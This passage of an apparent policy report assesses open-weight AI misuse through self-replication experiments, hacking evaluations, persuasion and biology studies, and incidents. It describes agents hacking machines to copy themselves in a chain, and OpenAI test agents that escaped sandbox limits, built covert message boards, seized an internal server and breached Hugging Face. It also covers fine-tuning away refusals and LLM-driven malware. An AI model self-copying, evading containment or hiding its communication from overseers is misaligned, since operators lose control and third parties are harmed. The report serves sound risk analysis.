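The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 47% for the 27-billion-parameter model's 33%, and from about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6's 81%. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap between those two models is real, but the small Qwen model and GPT-5.4 may not be exactly tied.

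Opus 4.6 took full control of the target in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29 of those 35, compared with 28 of 48 runs and 16 of those 28 for Qwen3.6-27B. According to Air and colleagues, most failures after a successful break-in happened because the agent ran out of context or time, which a better harness might fix. The open-weight models ran in publicly available harnesses and split the job between two agents, while each closed model worked as a single agent in a custom harness, so the table doesn't compare the models alone.

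Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3.6-27B outperformed the previous generation's model with 122 billion parameters. An older Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never produced a working copy in 25 runs, but its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31. There were too few runs to measure the improvement, but the results fit the hardware evidence that capabilities soon reach smaller models.

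The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and put a website with a different flaw on each of the last three. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single instruction. It broke into the second machine and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

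One successful chain proves that a model can copy itself from machine to machine, but it is little evidence of how often this would work. With a 33% success rate per machine and a single try for each copy, about one chain in 27 would get through three machines. In separate tests with the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 19% on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse.

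Earlier tests had left out the break-in or the copying. In a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, described by Air and colleagues, an older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of runs, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target. RepliBench, also from 2025, tested the necessary skills separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of its 20 task groups when given ten tries at each task. AISI, which tracks the same kind of ability, saw success rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 and observed no model trying to copy itself unprompted.

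Palisade's agents were also following instructions, so the experiment shows that a person could launch a self-copying agent. It does not show that a model would start copying itself unasked.

### What the copies needed from other people

Once a copy was running, it used its own weights on the captured machine, so there was no provider that could withdraw the model. The agents logged in with passwords taken from the targets and used ordinary system tools, so they never needed an agent protocol, a registry or a revocable credential of their own. In the earlier formula, the share of harm that passes through the protocol is therefore zero, which makes the protocol's gain zero regardless of its design.

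This is the clearest experimental support for the critics' argument. An intruder exploits a mistake in the target's defences without asking permission, so a rule about which agents to deal with never applies. An attacker who wanted the copies to share what they found would need a way for them to communicate, but could use a private channel or a peer-to-peer network that no one controls.

Unlike the original on the fraudster's home computer, the copies run on hacked machines. The legitimate owner of a hacked machine has every reason to shut the copy down, and often a cloud company could do so too. Each copy is therefore easier to stop than the original, but the owner has to notice it first, and stopping one copy leaves the rest running.

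Air and colleagues report that a single copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up. If one attempt in three works and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a copy could produce a successor every hour and a half to three hours. They also cite a 2024 median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days, the first copy alone would produce at least 80 successors if it never ran out of equally weak machines to attack. New copies would then appear faster than existing ones were removed, as in the case Qu and colleagues describe.

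Self-copying would run out of suitable machines, probably soon. Each target needs a processor with enough memory to run the model. The largest Qwen model in the experiment needed a server with two 80 GB accelerators or something similar, and the smaller models ran on one. Few internet-facing machines have such hardware. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that have it, can be reached and can be broken into. They did not test this step, as the agents were given the target machine from the start.

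The targets were also much weaker than most real ones. Each website had one simple flaw, no further protection such as a firewall or software that watches for intruders, and nobody defending it. Each also exposed a password that gave access to the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. AISI's older network also had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Its December tests added antivirus software and other basic protections, and an open-weight model still got through one of the networks in three runs out of ten. None of the tests so far shows how these models would do against an active security team.

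Stopping a closed model through its provider would not necessarily end an attack. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so in every successful run it installed Qwen's. Its provider could have stopped Opus 4.6 during the attack, but could not have stopped the Qwen copy it left behind. That copy would be a much weaker attacker, since the same Qwen model succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. The lag between open and closed models would therefore slow the spread after the first machine, even in an attack that a frontier model began.

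In a minority of runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Hugging Face could have prevented this only by blocking downloads of a popular public model for everyone, and the agents could still have copied the weights from the first machine.

The models that hacked best in these tests are too large for a home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre accelerators, and Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on a model that needs about twenty of them. The exception is Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a consumer card at 4 bits, though Palisade ran it on an 80 GB accelerator. An attacker who wants K3.1 Pro's skill without relying on any provider needs the private server described earlier.

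### Absolute ability and ability relative to defenders

The tests compare open-weight models with closed ones, but an attack's success also depends on the target's defenses. A model five months behind the frontier may not be dangerous if the people it attacks have the frontier model.

Those who stress relative ability point out that defenders get the better model first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before any comparable model was widely available, and Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time. If defenders use it to find and fix the vulnerabilities that the next open-weight model could exploit, few will remain when that model is released.

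Whether this works depends on how quickly the fixes reach the machines that need them. Suppose a defender with a closed model finds a flaw today, an open-weight model becomes able to find it after L months, and the owner of a machine installs the fix after T months. The machine is then exposed for

exposure = T − L

or not at all if T is smaller than L. With a lag of five months, a laptop that updates every week is safe from this particular flaw. A factory controller that its owner updates once a year is exposed for seven months. If the lag grew to seven months, the controller would still be exposed for five.

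In the Firefox test, the lag did not protect users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaw from the fix, so an attacker could start only once Mozilla published it, and users were at risk if the model finished before they had the update. If an update takes a week to arrive and the model needs two days, users are exposed for five days, whether or not a closed model could have finished in one. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster, which shortens the exposure whichever model the attacker has. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

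A model's absolute ability matters even more where nobody is improving the defences. The joint assessment concluded from K3's one complete run that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it has initial access. Mythos 5 makes a small company with such a network safer only if somebody uses it on the company's behalf and then carries out the repairs. The steady lag is little help to that company, for which the important change since July is that the best open-weight model can now sometimes get through a network with basic protections.

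Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that crossing such a threshold changes much. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of new harm. He argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. By the end of October, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had made him less sure, and he questioned having called what was coming "fine". He still largely stood by his argument, partly because open models also help defenders and partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack, since somebody still has to get people to visit the web page that reads their files.

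Anthropic's post on Firefox and Windows fixes makes the same point about the other steps, and adds that scarce expertise used to limit building the exploit more than any other step. If so, open-weight models have removed the hardest obstacle for many attackers, and the remaining steps are closer to ordinary criminal work. A month without reports of such attacks is weak evidence against this, because victims take time to discover an intrusion and often never learn what software the intruder used.

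Relative ability probably matters more for software whose makers use the best models and whose users update quickly, so a lag of even a few months is valuable there. But many systems are poorly maintained, and an open-weight model only has to be good enough to hack them. Their owners can use the lag to estimate roughly when that will happen, though the Firefox and network tests suggest that it already has for some systems.

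## Studies of fraud, persuasion and biological harm

Hacking tests are easy to score because an exploit either works or doesn't. Fraud and persuasion depend on how people react, and biological harm depends on what people can do in a laboratory, so researchers have to recruit participants and wait for results. Most of the experiments below therefore tested models from 2024 or 2025, which the best open-weight models have since overtaken.

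### Fraud and single messages

The fraudster's agent needs to write an invoice that a bookkeeper will pay, and criminals already use AI for such work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but says that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. Victims usually can't tell which model wrote a scam, so their reports don't show whether a small model would have been enough.

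Experiments on political messages give indirect evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. They found that persuasiveness increased with model size, but with sharply diminishing returns. The frontier models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large or smaller, and their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. They also note that models can already write political messages as persuasive as human-written ones.

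If invoices work the same way, a small local model is good enough once it can reliably write a coherent invoice with the right details, which should be easy for a current 27-billion-parameter model. Politics is an imperfect stand-in, though, because a reader risks nothing by agreeing with a message, while a bookkeeper is spending the firm's money and may look for a matching order. None of the experiments described here counted payments or clicks on phishing links.

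Using a weaker model could still reduce a fraudster's income. Suppose, with invented figures, that one recipient in 500 complains and that a single complaint closes the email account. An account then sends 500 invoices on average before it closes. It would bring in an average of five payments if a frontier model's invoices fooled one firm in 100, and 2.5 if a local model's fooled one in 200. The fraudster could make up the difference by opening twice as many accounts. Extra invoices cost about a cent each to write, so the main limit is the supply of accounts, which email companies control. A company that makes accounts harder to open reduces the fraudster's income whichever model wrote the invoices.

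### Persuasion in conversation

Some frauds require a conversation because the victim asks questions before paying. The largest experiments on persuasive conversation again concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults for three experiments in which people discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

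The table shows how much each of several changes added to the shift in opinion.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
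| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote at least 12 possible replies. A reward model, which is a second model that scores the replies, chose the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model.

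Meta used about 50 times as much computation to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, as it used for the one with 8 billion. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, that difference amounts to about 2.7 points, and the gain from a reward model makes up for most of it.

Llama 3.1 8B takes up only 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. But the experiment did not demonstrate a fully local persuader, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could have withdrawn that model. An operator could probably train an open-weight model to do the same job but would need conversations with known outcomes, and the researchers used 56,283 of them. Fraudsters routinely collect such data by seeing who pays, whereas propagandists rarely learn whose mind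 has changed.

The best closed models were still more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with about 9 for the small model with its reward model, though the figures come from separate experiments. Differences in later training mattered more than size among closed models too, since GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

Persuasiveness depended heavily on how many checkable claims a model made. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and roughly 30% were inaccurate. But telling the largest Llama model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

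These results probably overstate what a propagandist could achieve. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot. GPT-4o's effect also faded, with 36% to 42% of it remaining after a month. A local model seems good enough for much political persuasion, but its operator still has to find people willing to talk to it, usually through accounts on somebody else's platform.

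### Novices in the laboratory

Unlike fraud and persuasion, biological harm requires laboratory work as well as good text. The best evidence therefore comes from observing people attempt that work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a session on using language models. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

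Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about three quarters.

There were signs of a modest benefit at earlier stages. More people in the group with models got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of that group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group (P = 0.059). An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they struggled with manual skills that are easier to learn by watching than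 by reading.

Models help novices much more with work done on a computer than with physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices, 47 of them with a scientific background, worked on biology questions and programming tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that draws the same contrast between digital analysis and physical work.

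*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift since 2023. A 2024 exercise with 15 teams found no significant benefit from adding a language model to web search. A later trial reported a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with Claude Sonnet 4, while a laboratory study of eight people found no evidence of a benefit. The studies used different tasks and scoring, so the ratios are not comparable.

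The large laboratory trial tested only closed models. On general benchmarks, however, models that fit on one graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier, so a home computer can probably now run a model about as capable as those in the trial. If so, the result is a rough guide to how much a novice could gain from a local model today, although small models may know less specialised biology than their general scores suggest. The result is a weaker guide to current frontier models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites newer work in which frontier models accurately guided a user through a complete virology procedure.

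### Worst-case tests of open-weight models

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, so testing the model as released may understate the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals without reducing its general ability, then trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser.

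The resulting model scored below o3, OpenAI's closed model from that April, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, and led by one point on the exception. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

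OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Wallace and colleagues also didn't give rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models.

The 2025 finding is no reassurance about the open-weight models of 2026. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as "High" in biology. In July 2026 CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out several months after ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's comparison covers mathematics, software and general science, so it doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 has crossed the biology threshold.

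The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. On 100 questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% beats the median expert answering questions in their own field. One of the 13, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a workstation, so answering such questions at an expert's level no longer requires a closed model or a server.

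Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. An expert scored the plans. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.1.

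The company concluded that neither model gives novices "material bio uplift", but the trial can't establish this because it had no group working without AI. It does suggest that most novices make little progress in five hours with either model. The one high score is still worrying, since an attack would need only one person to succeed. Beam's low scores may also partly reflect refusals. In a separate test of 398 high-risk requests, Beam refused 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%, while ten of the other eleven models refused 36% or fewer. An attacker with the weights could train Beam not to refuse and might then get more help from it.

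Published government tests of open-weight models have measured their willingness to help with biology more than their ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models did, though less often than other Chinese models it had tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, also compared ability and found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks and refused none of the tasks it received.

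### Removing knowledge before training

Developers can't recall a model after release, but they can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the removed topics and did as well as the others on other topics.

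Restoring the missing knowledge was also harder than undoing earlier safeguards. Attackers can usually reverse refusal training within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That protects less than it seems to. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that such an attack would take about 10 hours on one data-centre processor and cost around $50, assuming that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Kimi K3 uses about 15 times as many parameters for each token, so the same amount of training would cost perhaps $750. The real cost would probably be higher, because a larger model may need more text and K3 needs many linked processors to hold its weights. Even so, it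 would deter few people who could already run K3 on a private server.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested data filtering on models that work with proteins instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse with viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect was greater in larger models and cost more to reverse, but reversing it in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, still cost only $47 to $79.

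An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An agent with a web browser can fetch some of the information its developer filtered out. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and less against an expert with a collection of papers.

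Mild filtering of training data may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding skills. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it builds on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

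### Harms that never reach a protocol

An agent protocol can affect only the harm that passes through it, so it can't stop someone from asking a local model about biology. The first outsiders who could intervene are the companies that sell materials and equipment. If someone orders through an agent, a supplier could demand a verified identity under the protocol's rules. But suppliers also sell to people who order directly, so they need checks that work for every customer.

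Persuasion and fraud involve other parties, but these are mostly people. Chatbots reach them through social media, and false invoices reach them by email, so agent protocols currently do almost nothing to prevent either harm.

Protocol design could come to matter a good deal for stopping fraud, even when the fraudster's model runs locally. If a plumbing firm let an agent receive and pay its invoices, and that agent accepted them only from other agents with valid credentials, the fraudster's agent would have to obtain credentials or find another victim. The design would matter less if the firm still accepted invoices by email as well.

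Protocols have the best chance of stopping harms that require many agents to cooperate, but the studies in this section provide no evidence about such harms. Each study tested a model alone or paired one person with AI assistance. None tested, for example, whether a hundred accounts that support each other's claims persuade more people than a hundred working separately, or whether agents could divide up a fraud so that no bank or email company saw enough of it to become suspicious. A useful experiment would give two groups of agents the same model and computing budget, and let only one group exchange messages.

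A study of whether protocol design matters would also have to consider who owns the agents. A hundred agents run by one operator can communicate over a private channel, so a public protocol's rules matter only when a harmful agent needs help from other people's agents, such as a specialist it hires to forge a document. It is unknown how much harm depends on such help.

The last table combines these findings with the hacking results. "Small" means a model that fits on one consumer graphics card, and "large open-weight" means one that needs a server.

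| Harm | Model that probably suffices | Needs other agents? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices and routine scam emails | Small | No, but it needs email and a bank | Weak: inferred from political messages |
| Persuasion by a single written message | Small | No | Strong for opinions, though the models date from 2024 |
| Persuasion in conversation | Small, with a reward model | No | Strong for paid participants, weak for ordinary life; the reward model was not local |
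| Breaking into a weakly defended network | Large open-weight; small for the easiest targets | No | Moderate: simulations without active defenders |
| Reliably building the most serious browser exploits | Frontier | No | Moderate: few models and tests |
| Answering expert-level biology questions | One that fits on a workstation | No | Strong for test questions |
| Helping a novice complete dangerous laboratory work | Unknown; frontier models of mid-2025 gave no significant help | No, but it needs materials and a laboratory | Moderate for 2025 models, weak for current ones |
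| Harm by many cooperating agents | Unknown | Yes, though one operator may own them all | None from these studies |

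## Incidents and deployments involving open-weight models

The studies above did not test harm by many cooperating agents, but the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a real example of such harm. Because the attackers ran on closed models and the defenders used an open-weight model, the breach is also a useful test of how well a provider can stop its own agents.

### The Hugging Face breach

The attacking agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off some of their safeguards. The agents worked in sealed test environments and were not supposed to reach the internet freely, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages.

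The agents began using that server to communicate. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By early July, agents had taken administrator control of the server and overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7. The next day, agents started a new board by writing messages as folder names. They then developed what OpenAI calls a "more structured protocol" for sorting messages, addressing each other, sharing tools and settling conflicts.

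On July 10 an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which it had found in a public dataset. Agents in several tests had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. Using exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software, they ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI controlled the models, the hardware, the harness and the message board, so it could have stopped the attack at any point. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the agents reached the internet on July 8, OpenAI took 11 days to detect suspicious activity and another day to begin containing it. Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by then. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that the company closed the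 flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

A provider's power to stop an agent is therefore of little use if nobody at the provider notices the harm. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, so the delay may not reflect how it handles customers' agents.

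Safeguards on hosted models did hinder the defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and first tried closed models through their providers. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026). His company's business depends on open models, but it did need one for this analysis. Hugging Face also wrote in its disclosure that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

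Epoch AI wrote in August that open-weight models did not yet have the level of hacking ability involved. That is less reassuring now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. If a criminal ran a similar attack from a private server, Hugging Face's defences would work as before, but no provider would later find that the attack had come from its own machines.

The breach also shows that rules written into protocols like MCP or A2A do not apply to agents that communicate through folder names, wherever the model runs. But the improvised board relied on a server with an owner, and OpenAI could have closed the board permanently if anyone responsible for incident response had understood what it was.

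### Malware that calls a language model

Some malware queries a language model while running on a victim's computer. The model writes commands to suit that machine, so antivirus software has no fixed text to look for. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) lists five families of this malware. Three call a hosted model, one uses whatever AI tool it finds on the victim's computer, and one runs an open-weight model locally.

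LameHug, malware from 2025, queries Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on Hugging Face's machines. The model supplies Windows commands for exploring the victim's computer and stealing data. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes one version that is disguised as an image generator while a hidden part of the program queries the model. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 16 GB, too much for many victims' computers, so the attacker avoids a serious hardware problem by using a hosted copy.

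Hugging Face can intervene by revoking the token, a kind of password, that LameHug needs for each request. But a free account requires no payment details, so an attacker can easily get another token. Fishbein could not establish whether the malware carries a token or registers for one as it runs. If it carries one, a single revocation could disable many copies at once. A company whose staff don't need Hugging Face could also block all traffic to it.

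PromptLock doesn't need a model provider because it calls gpt-oss-20b on the infected machine through Ollama, a program for running models locally. The security company ESET found it in August 2025. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* explains that it came from an academic study by researchers at New York University, who built it to show that a local model could direct ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for money.

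PromptLock's requirements are modest but awkward for an attacker. Splunk tested it on a virtual machine with 16 GB of memory and eight processor cores. The infected computer also needs Ollama and a model file of at least 10 GB, and somebody might notice a download of that size. The owner can still switch the computer off, but this won't recover files that PromptLock has already encrypted.

Attackers can also use local models that belong to other people. Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Fishbein cites a survey that found more than 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, and describes a criminal service that sells access to hijacked ones. These attackers don't need to buy hardware, and no provider is watching them. Each server's owner could end the abuse by closing the connection, but usually doesn't know about it.

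Fishbein considers exposed servers a more durable source of computing than stolen credentials. She collected 647 AI service credentials that developers had left in their software, and about 99.5% no longer worked. Some had probably expired, but she thinks providers search for leaked credentials and revoke them automatically. If so, revocation works well when one company both issues a credential and checks it.

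### Hacking campaigns in 2026

In the best-documented 2026 cyberattack campaign with an open-weight model, a Chinese-speaking attacker connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and sent it instructions through Telegram. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, published its analysis of the campaign on July 30. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that after a single instruction, the agent searched for recently published security flaws and chose its own targets.

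The campaign had only limited success. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports 460 targets and three compromised systems, and says the agent stole the login data. But Unit 42's own summary attributes the confirmed damage to manual exploitation, which suggests that the human operator carried out the successful attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports a failed attempt to use DeepSeek against Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

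Cybersecurity Dive refers to DeepSeek's "AI platform", so the model probably ran on DeepSeek's servers. If so, DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account. Telegram could have blocked the attacker's messages to the agent, though another messaging service would have worked just as well.

Another group, which Google's threat-intelligence team calls UNC6508, targets American academic, medical and military research institutions. Google considers these targets consistent with Chinese state interests. According to Gizmodo's account of Google's September report, the group ran an open model inside its targets' cloud accounts, which gave it free computing and left less of a trail than a commercial AI service would have. Google also observed the group researching how to run open models locally.

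The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intrusion from the same report in which an attacker used one leaked token to set up AI services and powerful processors in a victim's cloud account, then tried to get more. Revoking the token early enough could have prevented the intrusion. Cloud companies can also limit how many processors a customer may start without approval, which would restrict an intruder even before anyone noticed the theft.

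| Case | Model | Where it ran | Who could have stopped it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Two closed OpenAI models | OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by removing the agents' access |
| LameHug | Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B, open-weight | Hugging Face's hosting service | Hugging Face, the victim | Unclear |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b, open-weight | The infected computer | Its owner | Research prototype, so nothing to stop |
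| DeepSeek campaign | DeepSeek, open-weight | Probably DeepSeek's servers | DeepSeek, Telegram, the targets | Some attacks failed; how the campaign ended is unclear |
| UNC6508 | An unnamed open model | Victims' cloud accounts | The victims, their cloud companies | Unclear |

None of these is a confirmed case of a criminal running a capable model on their own hardware, which is the critics' central example. In every case except PromptLock, an outside company ran the model or rented out the machines. Where the outcome is known, however, the target stopped the attack, rather than the company running the model.

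### Why local use rarely appears in the record

Investigators learn about AI's role in an attack mainly from the traces it leaves, and a local model leaves fewer. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset, had collected 289 reported attacks by November 17. Its strongest grade of evidence includes providers' records, which don't exist for a local model. Only 119 entries name a model, so the other 59% can't be used to tell whether the model was open or closed, or where it ran. By its own account, the dataset counts only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

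Incident records can badly understate the share of attacks that use local models if investigators detect those attacks less often. Suppose investigators hear about roughly one in five attacks that use hosted models and one in fifty that use local ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the record would contain about ten hosted cases for every local one.

Some investigators avoid this problem by examining attackers' machines. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that the security team Cisco Talos collected from such machines. But the logs came from applications such as Claude Code and Gemini, so they cover only cloud-based AI. Unit 42 could examine the DeepSeek campaign from the inside because the agent mistakenly exposed its own files to the internet. The same mistake could expose an attacker who uses a local model, but this will be rare.

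Internet scans can detect some locally run software, but only if its owner has left it exposed to the internet. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), researchers counted 8,427 exposed installations of ARTEX, an AI hacking harness. About 90% first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the software. Publicity about the removal may have attracted users, and the count does not measure attacks. Still, it suggests that taking down the original copy of a harness, like taking down the original copy of model weights, achieves little once people have begun to share it.

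### How much open-weight use is hosted

Hosted use is large and much easier to measure than local use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. At that rate, Fireworks would process the 100 trillion tokens covered by the OpenRouter study described earlier in about two and a half days.

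Matching Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day on home computers would be difficult. An RTX 5090 generating 70 tokens per second produces about 6 million a day, so generating 40 trillion would take more than 6 million cards. The real number would be lower, because Fireworks' total probably includes input tokens, which a card processes faster than it generates output. Much of the work open-weight models do still passes through companies that can ban a customer.

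But token volume is a poor measure of harm. The fraudster's 1,200 invoices a day would take about 6 million tokens, less than a millionth of Fireworks' daily total. A home computer could easily generate them without affecting any usage statistics. The hosting figures don't measure how many criminals run models at home, but they do show that when an attack is reported to have used an "open-weight model", a hosting company may still have been able to cut it off.

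### Models with safeguards removed

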